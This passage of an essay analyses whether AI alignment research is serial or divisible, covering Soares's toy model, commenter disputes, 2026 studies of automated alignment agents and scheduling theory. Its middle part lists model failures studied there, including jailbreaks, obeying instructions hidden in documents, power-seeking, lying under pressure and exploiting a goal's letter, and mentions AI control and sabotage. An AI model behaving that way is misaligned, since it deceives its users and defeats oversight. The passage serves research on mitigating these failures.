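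People who broadly accepted this rule still disagreed about how to classify particular fields, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. One reader took Soares to mean that Anthropic's interpretability work was mostly parallelisable. Another argued that parts of it were serial, because somebody had to find a good way to interpret modern language models before many people could apply it. This second reader cited a recent discovery that changing one component of a network made more of its neurons understandable. Like "cancer" in 1971, "interpretability" covers problems that need very different numbers of steps.

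Later events give this argument some support. *Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs*, a 2026 post about which research to automate, describes a "massive influx" of people into interpretability a couple of years earlier. They could often explain 40 to 60 percent of some behaviour, by one measure, which looked like progress, but what safety researchers care about might only become visible at 99 percent or more. According to the post, the field changed course partly because other researchers objected. If so, someone had to work out what to measure before the extra people could help much. However, the account is one writer's recollection and doesn't measure what the newcomers added.

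Another commenter objected that all of Soares's examples, including Einstein and Grothendieck, came from mathematics and theory, which are unusually serial. Engineering can go much faster with more people, as it does in wartime. A defender of Soares answered that he chose examples from mathematics and theory because nobody yet knew even in principle how to align a very capable AI. Once someone had invented a framework, a huge number of engineers could help carry it out, as happened with the classification of finite simple groups.

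But another commenter found Soares convincing only if successful alignment requires a comprehensive theory. Researchers might instead develop a less rigorous craft that keeps each generation of AI safe enough to help align the next one. The theory would still have to be developed serially, but this wouldn't be a bottleneck because nobody would have to finish it before the deadline.

### Whether researchers "stack"

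In 2023 Soares added to this argument that alignment researchers don't seem to "stack", meaning that adding more of them to a problem doesn't seem to shorten the time it takes by much. Unlike the earlier forecasts, this claim was about something people could already observe, although he had not measured it.

A commenter who had worked in both academia and industry was not surprised, and gave two other explanations. First, he said, research groups undervalue good managers, who can prevent burnout and keep several people working on the same task. Second, few pairs of researchers are compatible. He estimated the odds at between 1 in 200 and 1 in 1,000 that two competent people share a way of looking at a new problem and get on well enough to make each other more productive. He thought it natural that about ten new alignment researchers had not yet produced such a pair.

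If he meant the odds for any given pair, the arithmetic supports him. Ten people form 45 pairs, so the chance that at least one pair matches is only about 4 to 20 percent. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs, of which about 5 to 25 would match on average. There could therefore be almost no stacking in a small field even if the right pairs could divide the work very well. His odds are a personal impression, and we can't tell from Soares's observation which explanation is right. A funder could learn more by giving some groups an experienced manager, helping some researchers find compatible partners, and comparing their progress with that of people working alone.

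The same commenter suggested forming a hundred or even a thousand small teams, each with a mathematician, a programmer, a machine learning theorist and a manager, in the hope that 1 percent would succeed. Like funding rival approaches to one goal, this would improve the odds of success without shortening the serial chain. Someone else proposed speeding up individual researchers by giving them expert tutors and having other people mow their lawns. That could shorten the chain a little, but it is very unlikely to cut it from 25 years to five.

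### Automated researchers and ten known failures

In 2026 two studies tested AI agents on alignment problems. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, published in April, nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for better ways to train a strong AI model using only a weaker model's judgements. A score of 0 meant the strong model did no better than its weak teacher, and 1 meant it reached its full ability. Two human researchers had reached 0.23 in seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

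Each of the nine agents began with a different vague hint about where to look, and they shared their findings. Without the hints, they soon settled on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still scored almost three times as high as the humans. Extra agents therefore added less when they had similar ideas, as Trammell had suggested would happen with copies of one model. But Anthropic did not compare nine agents with one, so we can't tell how much time the other eight saved.

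Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, reported a larger study in August. They chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public tests already measure:

- agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs
- obeying harmful requests disguised by a "jailbreak"
- following instructions hidden in a document
- seeking power
- lying under pressure
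- making claims that a source doesn't support
- social bias
- revealing private information
- exploiting the letter of a goal against its intent
- sounding confident when unsure

For each failure, four agents first surveyed earlier research. Five others, running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read what the others had tried, wrote up a new training method and used it to train a small language model for about half an hour. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it on a shared forum. The score was the geometric mean of the improvements on several tests, so an agent could not do well by improving on only one. For example, closing 81 percent of the gap to a perfect result on one test and 1 percent on another would give a score of 9 percent, while an ordinary average would give 41 percent.

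The agents improved the models on all ten failures. Their best methods also worked on a test they had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Twenty-eight people with at least a year's experience in AI safety also had up to eight hours each to propose a method, and they produced 30 ideas covering seven of the failures. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, taking an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, according to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap and the humans 20 percent.

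The humans had to submit their ideas without seeing any results, while the agents could keep trying. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts on each failure, so some of their lead was probably luck. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the result as evidence that agents can supply many promising methods for people to refine, rather than as a direct comparison between agents and humans.

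The result fits Soares's rule, since all ten failures are defined by how a model behaves. But it doesn't show that the work was divisible. The five agents made about 150 attempts, or roughly 30 in a row each. If 150 agents had made one attempt each at the same time, they might have done just as well in an hour or two, or much worse. Later attempts generally scored higher, which suggests that agents were learning from previous rounds. If so, at least part of the work was serial, but the rounds were so short that all of them took only two days.

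In one run on the first failure in the list, the agents could not read each other's results. They closed 17.1 percent of the gap, compared with 23.3 percent when they could. The forum may have let them build on one another's methods, or may only have kept them from repeating each other's work. The difference may also be chance, because Chen and colleagues ran each version once. They could measure how much of the work is serial by holding the total number of attempts at 150 and varying the number of agents. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) reports that four parallel agents beat one on three of four general research tasks, but it tested no more than four agents and did not study alignment.

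Human advice made little difference to the agents' performance. Chen and colleagues ran 30 trials that each began with one of the human ideas and 30 in which the agents chose their own direction, and both groups did about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. This seems to conflict with the April study, where different starting points helped a lot, but the two studies used different models and problems. In the August study, the agents mostly converged on one approach to each failure and still improved.

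Neither study shows how well such methods work on the models that companies sell. When Anthropic tried the best method from April on Claude Sonnet 4, it found no statistically significant improvement. The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* puts the gain at half a point. Chen and colleagues had more success with an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, an agent running Claude Sonnet 5 brought the early version's safety score to 65 percent, while the version Anthropic released scored 72 percent. These scores cover only the ten known failures.

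Most importantly, people had already specified the problems in both studies. Anthropic chose a problem with a single objective measure of success. Chen and colleagues first called their study *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* and later added "well-characterized" to the title. The studies therefore tested work near the parallelisable end of Soares's scale, not the conceptual end.

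Chen and colleagues also suggest that some failures may appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, and that researchers may need many such runs to observe them reliably. They worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than AI's capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Yudkowsky had reached a similar conclusion in 2013, but he expected the delay to come from a chain of insights, not from slow experiments. Faster ways to bring out rare failures would shorten the delay Chen and colleagues describe, but not the one Yudkowsky expected.

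### Work that is easy to check

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith suggested in 2025 sorting alignment research by how people can tell whether it is good. Sometimes there is a number to improve, such as how often a model lies. More often, researchers have to interpret their results, but can test an interpretation with further experiments, as in biology or physics. He calls this empirical alignment research. In conceptual research, such as work on the nature of agency or on plans that nobody can test yet, people can only think and argue about whether an idea is right. This has often failed to produce agreement, so Carlsmith expects conceptual research to be harder to automate safely.

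This distinction differs from the one Soares made, although both put theory on one side and experiments on the other. Work that is easy to check can still be serial. Mathematicians can check a proof of Fermat's last theorem, but they needed decades of new theory before they could write one. People can also do hard-to-check work in parallel. On the same afternoon, a hundred people can each write down a way that AI might go wrong, even if no experiment can settle which of them is right.

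Carlsmith notes that conceptual work may be easier to automate in one respect, because it doesn't have to wait for real-world experiments. An AI that thinks much faster than people do could work through a long chain of ideas quickly, but this helps only if someone can tell good ideas from bad ones along the way.

He also proposes a different order of work from the one Soares's argument favours. AI systems would first do a huge amount of empirical research, including experiments on how to supervise AI, which people would then use to automate conceptual research safely. He is cautiously optimistic that AI can safely reach the level of top human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that nobody can test, but he expects that building a safe superintelligence would eventually require more conceptual work. His plan would put off the longest sequence of work until AI can shorten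 it, so the field would lose time on that work if he is wrong.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that many alignment tasks are hard to supervise, so automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, even if no AI is trying to sabotage it. Extra agents would not help if they all made the same mistake. If people need weeks to think through each result before anyone can safely build on it, the checks can form a serial chain, even when agents produce the results almost instantly.

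*Desiderata of good problems to hand off to AIs* lists parallelisability and how easily researchers can fool themselves about progress as separate criteria. The post counts work as parallel if it has many threads that people can pursue without much context from the others. Its examples are the psychology of AI models and AI control, which tries to prevent harm from an AI that may be working against its users. It counts work as serial if progress depends on a central problem that is hard to break up, and it puts most theoretical work on the nature of intelligence in this group. It also distinguishes how many dependencies a task has from how long it takes. Building a good dataset may take weeks, for example, but many teams can build different datasets at once.

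The post sorts these fields much as Soares did, without new evidence. It argues that a central problem may be hard to break up partly because researchers don't understand it well enough. That is a good reason to expect trouble dividing the problem today, but the same lack of understanding means researchers can't rule out that someone will find a way.

### Who turns a worry into a problem

In March 2026, *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) made a more testable forecast. It argued that AI was rapidly taking over the technical execution of alignment research, and that the main bottleneck was turning vague worries into precise questions and judging which ones matter. It predicted that AI would probably not replace people in this work within 18 months, or by September 2027.

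The August study does not contradict Africa's forecast. Its agents did well without human ideas, but only after people had chosen the failures and the tests. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), from late October, is closer to what he had in mind. It reports an experiment on creating benchmarks, the kind of test that the August agents were given ready-made, and concludes that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in coming up with ideas. So far this agrees with his forecast, which has more than ten months left to run.

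Even if Africa is right, he has identified a bottleneck but not shown that it is serial. Several people can turn different worries into tests at the same time, just as several programmers can review different changes. The work would be serial only if researchers had to solve one of these problems before they could state the next.

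## How uncertainty changes the case for doing serial work first

A field that could sort its problems perfectly would start the serial ones first and leave the divisible ones to people who join later. In practice, some of the work a field starts early will turn out to be divisible, which weakens the case for favouring problems that look serial. Some of the work it puts off will turn out to contain a long chain of steps that must be done in order, which is a reason to look early at the problems that don't look serial.

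### Soares's toy model

Soares made his case for serial work with a toy model whose numbers he invented. In the model, making advanced AI safe takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 divide into 180 pieces that each take one person five years and can all be worked on at the same time. The other 100 form four chains of 25 years each, which extra people cannot shorten. If advanced AI is due in 26 years, Soares argued, bringing it forward by two years is a "death sentence", even if the field gets all 900 person-years of divisible work in exchange, because nobody can finish a 25-year chain in 24 years.

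Forty people could finish everything in 25 years, with four working on the chains in parallel and the other 36 each doing five pieces, one after another. If the deadline moves to year 24, each of the 36 has time for only four pieces. Nine extra people could do the remaining pieces, but adding people can't get the chains finished in time.

Some researchers who make AI more capable argue that safety work will go better once a dangerous system exists to study, because the field will then attract many more people and much more money. Soares replied that the added people and money would help only if little of the work is serial, because he expected the field to have a handful of years at most by then. If researchers first have to rebuild their basic concepts three times, even a very large field will struggle to do so in five years.

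A commenter applied the warning to serial work too. Suppose alignment takes three stages that must be done in order, each lasting at least five years, so the whole takes at least 15. A project that cuts the present stage from eight years to seven would save one year. But if it also brought advanced AI forward from year 16 to year 14, it would lose two, leaving less time than the 15-year minimum.

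Whether a project moves the deadline depends on how serial the work of building AI is. Another commenter observed that if this work also contained a long chain of sequential steps, research that advanced only its divisible part would hardly bring the date forward. The commenter guessed that Soares saw little serial work left in building AI. Anyone applying the toy model therefore has to judge the serial depth of two projects, and could misjudge either.

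The model also treats every year as equally useful. One reader thought the most valuable years would come after researchers understand roughly how powerful AI will work and before it far surpasses people. This reader guessed that doubling the length of that period would be worth 0.5 to 1 percent of the future. Someone else expected companies to build such an AI before anyone understood it, in which case the period would never exist.

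### Who assigns the researchers

The most general objection to Soares was that putting serial work first assumes "an omniscient and optimal allocator of researcher-hours". The commenter who raised it pointed out that institutions can fail, and that knowing where to assign researchers may depend on the results of the divisible work. When another reader asked why the argument needed such an allocator, the commenter conceded that it doesn't logically require one, but said that the further reality is from this ideal, the less it matters to favour work that looks serial.

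This weaker claim seems right, and it covers two kinds of failure. An allocator who isn't omniscient will mislabel some research problems, and one who isn't optimal may never get round to the work that the field put off. In the toy model, the field can leave the 180 pieces until year 20 only if 180 people turn up then and each takes a different piece.

Late recruits who follow money or prestige might instead crowd into a few of the 180 pieces and neglect others. In *On the Direction of Innovation*, Hopenhayn and Squintani (2021) conclude that people in a competitive market put too many resources into the research problems with the highest returns, and take up good problems too soon. People who join a crowded problem ignore the losses they impose on those already working on it. In the model, the total research effort is worth only as much as if everyone had worked on the least valuable problem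 that anyone solves. The model concerns competition for returns and not serial depth, so it only suggests how late recruits might behave.

### What wrong labels do to the strategy

Suppose 20 of 100 problems are serial and the other 80 are divisible. Experts correctly flag 70 percent of the serial problems (14) as serial, but also wrongly flag 30 percent of the divisible ones (24). Only 14 of the 38 flagged problems, or 37 percent, are then serial, compared with six of the 62 unflagged problems, or 10 percent.

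Now suppose that a given amount of early work is worth 1 on a serial problem and 0.1 on a divisible one, because other people will probably do the divisible work later. With perfect labels, early work would be worth ten times as much on a flagged problem as on an unflagged one. With the experts' labels, the values are:

flagged: 0.37 × 1 + 0.63 × 0.1 = 0.43

unflagged: 0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.1 = 0.19

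The advantage falls from 10:1 to about 2.3:1, which other considerations can easily outweigh. For example, a researcher who is three times as productive on an unflagged problem should work on that one, though with a tenfold advantage the flagged problem would still have been the better choice.

These error rates are invented, since nobody has measured how often experts misjudge which research is serial. The advantage also depends on how common serial problems are. If only five of the 100 problems were serial and the experts were as accurate as before, 11 percent of the flagged problems would be serial and the advantage would shrink to about 1.7:1.

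### A factor in the choice, not a filter

A 2026 dispute about which questions to postpone depended on similar arithmetic. A group of AI strategy researchers argued that people in their field should put off most questions about the later stages of AI development, such as how to govern space or which laws would suit a world with superintelligent agents. They expected AI to increase capacity for such research a hundredfold, and guessed this would take about five years, with a range of 1.5 to 15. In their view, work done before then would add little unless it informed decisions people had to make sooner or improved the help AI could give.

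A commenter agreed that this would follow if people knew which topics would receive so much work later. But suppose there is a 50 percent chance that AI does a hundred times as much work on a topic in time, and otherwise no extra work gets done. Early work keeps its full value half the time and less than 1 percent of it the other half, so its expected value roughly halves. For a particular person, one topic is often more than twice as good a choice as another, so halving a topic's value doesn't rule it out. If the chance is 90 percent, the value falls about tenfold, which is a strong reason to choose something else. The commenter concluded that people should consider timing when choosing what to work on, but shouldn't exclude topics because of it alone.

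The same reasoning suggests how a whole field might divide its effort. If returns are logarithmic, the value of one more hour on a topic is inversely proportional to the hours already spent on it. The best plan makes the next hour equally valuable on every topic, so the hours should be proportional to the chance that nobody will do the work later. For example, if three equally important topics have a 0, 50 and 90 percent chance of ample help later, a team of 16 would assign ten people to the first, five to the second and one to the third.

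One of the essay's writers accepted this arithmetic but disputed how to use it. If early work on a topic matters only when AI help fails to arrive, researchers should plan specifically for that situation rather than simply discount the topic. The writer was unsure whether their work would have more or less influence in that situation than in others. Researchers might also be able to make timely AI help more likely. The writer thought it was often reasonable to put the chance of such help above 90 percent. For example, people living before the industrial revolution could sensibly have predicted that there would be much more capacity for thinking about space before anyone reached the moon.

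The commenter agreed about planning for the specific situation but still found it hard to be more than 90 percent confident about many topics. Outsiders might not have access to the best AI systems. People might need the answers earlier than expected, because ideas take time to spread. AI might also become good at engineering well before it became good at conceptual or philosophical work.

This exchange was mostly about whether help will arrive, while the experts in the previous example were judging whether the work is serial. Both uncertainties affect how much the label matters. Valuing early work on a divisible problem at 0.1 is roughly the same as assuming a 90 percent chance that other people or AI systems will do it later. If that chance is 50 percent, the value rises to 0.5, and the label matters even less. The table shows the value of early work on a flagged problem divided by its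 value on an unflagged one, when 20 percent of problems are serial.

| How often the experts label a problem correctly | 90 percent chance of later help | 50 percent chance of later help |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always | 10 | 2 |
| 90 percent of the time | 5.8 | 1.6 |
| 70 percent of the time | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| 50 percent of the time | 1 | 1 |

Even perfectly labeling which problems are serial gives only a twofold advantage if later AI help is as likely to fail as to arrive. The numbers in the table are calculated as if that help does nothing for serial problems. They would be lower if AI could also shorten the chains of sequential steps.

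Another commenter noted that strategy research consists almost entirely of thinking, so it may be unusually safe to postpone. Other preparations, such as building systems to detect and resist dangerous pathogens or forming a political coalition, take time that better advice might not shorten much. The essay itself made an exception for a serial problem, how beings of vastly different abilities could relate to each other in healthy ways. The answer may not matter until late, but the essay included it among the questions to start on now because reaching it could take new theory and a lot of serial time.

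Soares didn't use seriality to rule out other research either. He wanted far more people to work on the theory of intelligent agents, but he was too pessimistic about that work to want everyone to switch to it.

### Hidden chains

So far, each problem has had value on its own, so a field that overlooks some serial problems still benefits from solving the others. In the toy model, every piece is necessary, so a single overlooked chain can make the whole project miss its deadline.

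Suppose each of the 180 five-year pieces independently has a 2 percent chance of hiding a 25-year chain. The chance that none of them does is 0.98^180, or less than 3 percent, so a planner who is 98 percent sure that each piece is divisible would almost certainly be wrong to assume that all of them are. On average, three or four pieces hide a chain. If researchers discover such a chain only after five years and start work on it then, they finish in year 30, four years after the deadline.

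Team size affects how soon researchers discover hidden chains. With a deadline in year 26, they have to discover a 25-year chain within the first year. A team of forty starts only 36 of the 180 pieces in the first five years. The other 144 wait until year 5, 10, 15 or 20, and the chance that at least one of them contains a hidden chain is about 95 percent. A team of 184 would start every piece on the first day. It would have no work left on the divisible pieces after year 5, but it would be much more likely to find the hidden chains in time.

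The overall risk would be below 5 percent only if each piece had less than about a 1 in 3,500 chance of containing a hidden chain. Experts who even occasionally confuse serial and divisible problems can't be that sure about each piece.

The result may be too pessimistic because it rests on two assumptions. The first is that the pieces are independent. If they all depended on the same unsolved conceptual question, they would tend to contain hidden chains together or not at all. In the extreme case, there is a 2 percent chance that every piece contains a hidden chain and a 98 percent chance that none does, so the risk to the project is only 2 percent. The second assumption is that the field needs every piece. If any 170 of the 180 were enough, the project would fail only if 11 or more contained hidden chains, and the chance of that is about one in a thousand. Finding ways to do without particular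 pieces may therefore protect a project more than better forecasts would.

When researchers can't reliably tell which problems are serial, someone choosing a problem to work on for years has reason to give less weight to whether it looks serial. The same unreliability is a reason for a field to look briefly at all of its problems.

### Short trials

A one-month trial of each of the 180 pieces would take 15 person-years, or 1.5 percent of the work in the toy model, and 15 people could finish the trials in the first year. The chance that at least one chain stays hidden is still 76 percent if the trials reveal 60 percent of the hidden chains, but falls to 30 percent if they reveal 90 percent.

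Trials would also raise false alarms. If they wrongly flagged a tenth of the divisible pieces and revealed 90 percent of the hidden chains, about 21 pieces would look serial but only three would be. In this model, false alarms do little harm because somebody has to do every piece anyway, so starting one early changes the order of the work but not the total. A false alarm does more harm if the early start keeps people from working on a real chain, or if better tools would soon have made the piece much easier.

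A month is probably too short to reveal 90 percent of hidden chains. Wiles had worked for seven years before a referee found the gap in his proof. Green had similar doubts about a pilot study for sequencing the human genome. Trials can also make an idea look less promising than it is, as when the AI agents studied by Kirgis and colleagues dropped their most ambitious ideas after a few hours of small experiments. A trial is more likely to be useful if the team makes even a rough attempt at the step it least understands instead of starting with the easy ones.

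The researchers who wanted to postpone most strategy questions also recommended a quick first analysis of many of them, partly in case they had misjudged what could wait. A commenter suggested that doing some of the work also gives people a better idea of what good work looks like when they hand it over to AI, just as people find it easier to hire for a job they know how to do.

### Starting long chains early

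Postponing a 25-year chain by five years changes the outcome only if the deadline falls between 25 and 30 years from now. An earlier deadline leaves too little time even if work starts now, and a later one leaves enough time even after the delay. Suppose someone thinks advanced AI has a 70 percent chance of arriving within 25 years, a 10 percent chance in the five years after that and a 20 percent chance later. Starting now instead of in five years raises the chance of finishing in time from 20 to 30 percent. Someone who is almost sure that AI will arrive within 15 years gains almost nothing by starting a 25-year chain.

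Researchers who follow the strategy of doing serial work first should therefore start with the chain that has the least time to spare among those the field can still finish. If the deadline is probably ten years away, they should start an eight-year chain before a 25-year one.

Soares acknowledged part of this difficulty in a footnote. He thought AI would probably arrive too soon for decades of further alignment work, but he expected more time in the futures that turn out well, so he planned for those. The writer in the 2026 exchange likewise wanted researchers to plan for situations where their work would matter. This makes sense if little can improve the other futures, but planning only for long ones would neglect a less complete approach that could succeed within ten years.

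### Tools that divide the work

The thread *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work* started from the premise that it is worth looking for ways to divide such work unless this is known to be impossible. The premise is reasonable, because computer scientists have found fast parallel methods for several tasks that had looked sequential.

Suppose a five-year project might produce a tool that halves the time needed to finish every chain. If researchers keep working on the chains in the meantime, 20 years of work remain in year 5, the tool cuts this to ten, and the chains end in year 15. If everyone waits for the tool, the chains end halfway through year 17. Both dates meet the deadline. But if the tool fails, the researchers who kept working finish in year 25, while those who waited finish in year 30. In the toy model, only four people are needed to keep the chains going and avoid this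 five-year delay.

Such a tool would also help with the hidden chains. Without it, researchers have to find a hidden 25-year chain within the first year to meet the deadline. The tool would shorten the chain to twelve and a half years, giving them thirteen and a half years to find it. The other remedies require some idea of where the long chains are, or at least a way to detect them, while a general tool helps wherever they turn out to be.

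General tools don't speed up every field. A better simulator doesn't make patients recover sooner, and better notation doesn't make cells divide faster. Tools also take time to develop. One commenter under Soares's essay proposed making adults much more intelligent, which might take 30 years and so would come too late for a deadline in year 26.

### Delaying the decision

A manager who doesn't know whether to divide a job can sometimes put off deciding. Computer scientists have studied this choice in a model where a scheduler assigns jobs to processors as they arrive, without knowing what will come next. Each job has a serial version, which runs on one processor, and a parallel version, which can run on many at once but may take more total work. Sheffield and Westover (2024), in *When to Give Up on a Parallel Implementation*, distinguish schedulers that must choose a version as soon as a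 job arrives, schedulers that may wait but can't switch versions afterwards, and schedulers that may abandon a job at any time and restart it in the other version.

Suppose a team of ten receives a job that would take one person ten weeks. Dividing it among several people raises the total work to 40 person-weeks, so ten people can finish it in four weeks. A week later, either nine more jobs of the same kind or none may arrive. The table shows when the team finishes all its work.

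| What the team does with the first job | Nine more jobs arrive | No more jobs arrive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives it to one person | week 11 | week 10 |
| Divides it and has to continue | week 13 | week 4 |
| Waits a week, then decides | week 11 | week 5 |
| Divides it, but may start again | week 11 | week 4 |

A team that can start again gets the best result whether or not the nine jobs arrive. If they do, it throws away ten person-weeks of work and gives each person one job. Waiting is almost as good, but wastes a week if nothing arrives. Both approaches avoid the worst outcomes by keeping the team's options open, without improving its forecasts.

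In *Scheduling Jobs with Work-Inefficient Parallel Solutions*, Kuszmaul and Westover (2024) measure the total time during which any job is unfinished, and compare schedulers with the best possible schedule made with every job known in advance. They prove that a simple scheduler that decides how to run each job as soon as it arrives takes at most three times as long as the best schedule. Another scheduler, which ignores how much work the divided versions would take, takes at most six times as long.

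A scheduler that doesn't know the cost of dividing a job and must decide at once how to run it can't always stay within a fixed multiple of the best schedule. If it gives the job to one processor, the job may have been perfectly divisible, and the other processors sit idle. If it divides the job, dividing may multiply the work, and later jobs have to wait. A scheduler can make up for not knowing the cost of dividing, but only if it can put off some of its decisions. A research manager who can't tell how well a problem would divide is in a similar position. Kuszmaul and Westover also show that no scheduler can always come arbitrarily close to the best schedule.

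These results apply only loosely to research. In the scheduling problem, every job has a divided version that works, but no one knows of such a version for a serial research problem. The guarantees also only limit the total time to a multiple of the best possible time. A field with 26 years to finish a 25-year chain would miss its deadline if it took even 1.1 times as long as necessary, and it can wait at most a year before starting the chain.

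Another difference is that a scheduler gains information by waiting for new jobs to arrive, while researchers may learn little about a problem until they work on it, as King and Wilson's study of time estimates suggests. The rule that allows a fresh start is therefore more useful for research than the rule that allows a delay. A team can start with whichever approach looks best, set a date for checking whether the work is dividing as expected, and change its approach if it isn't. Sheffield and Westover's schedulers can always abandon their progress, but a research group that has hired fifty people for a divided project may find that much harder.
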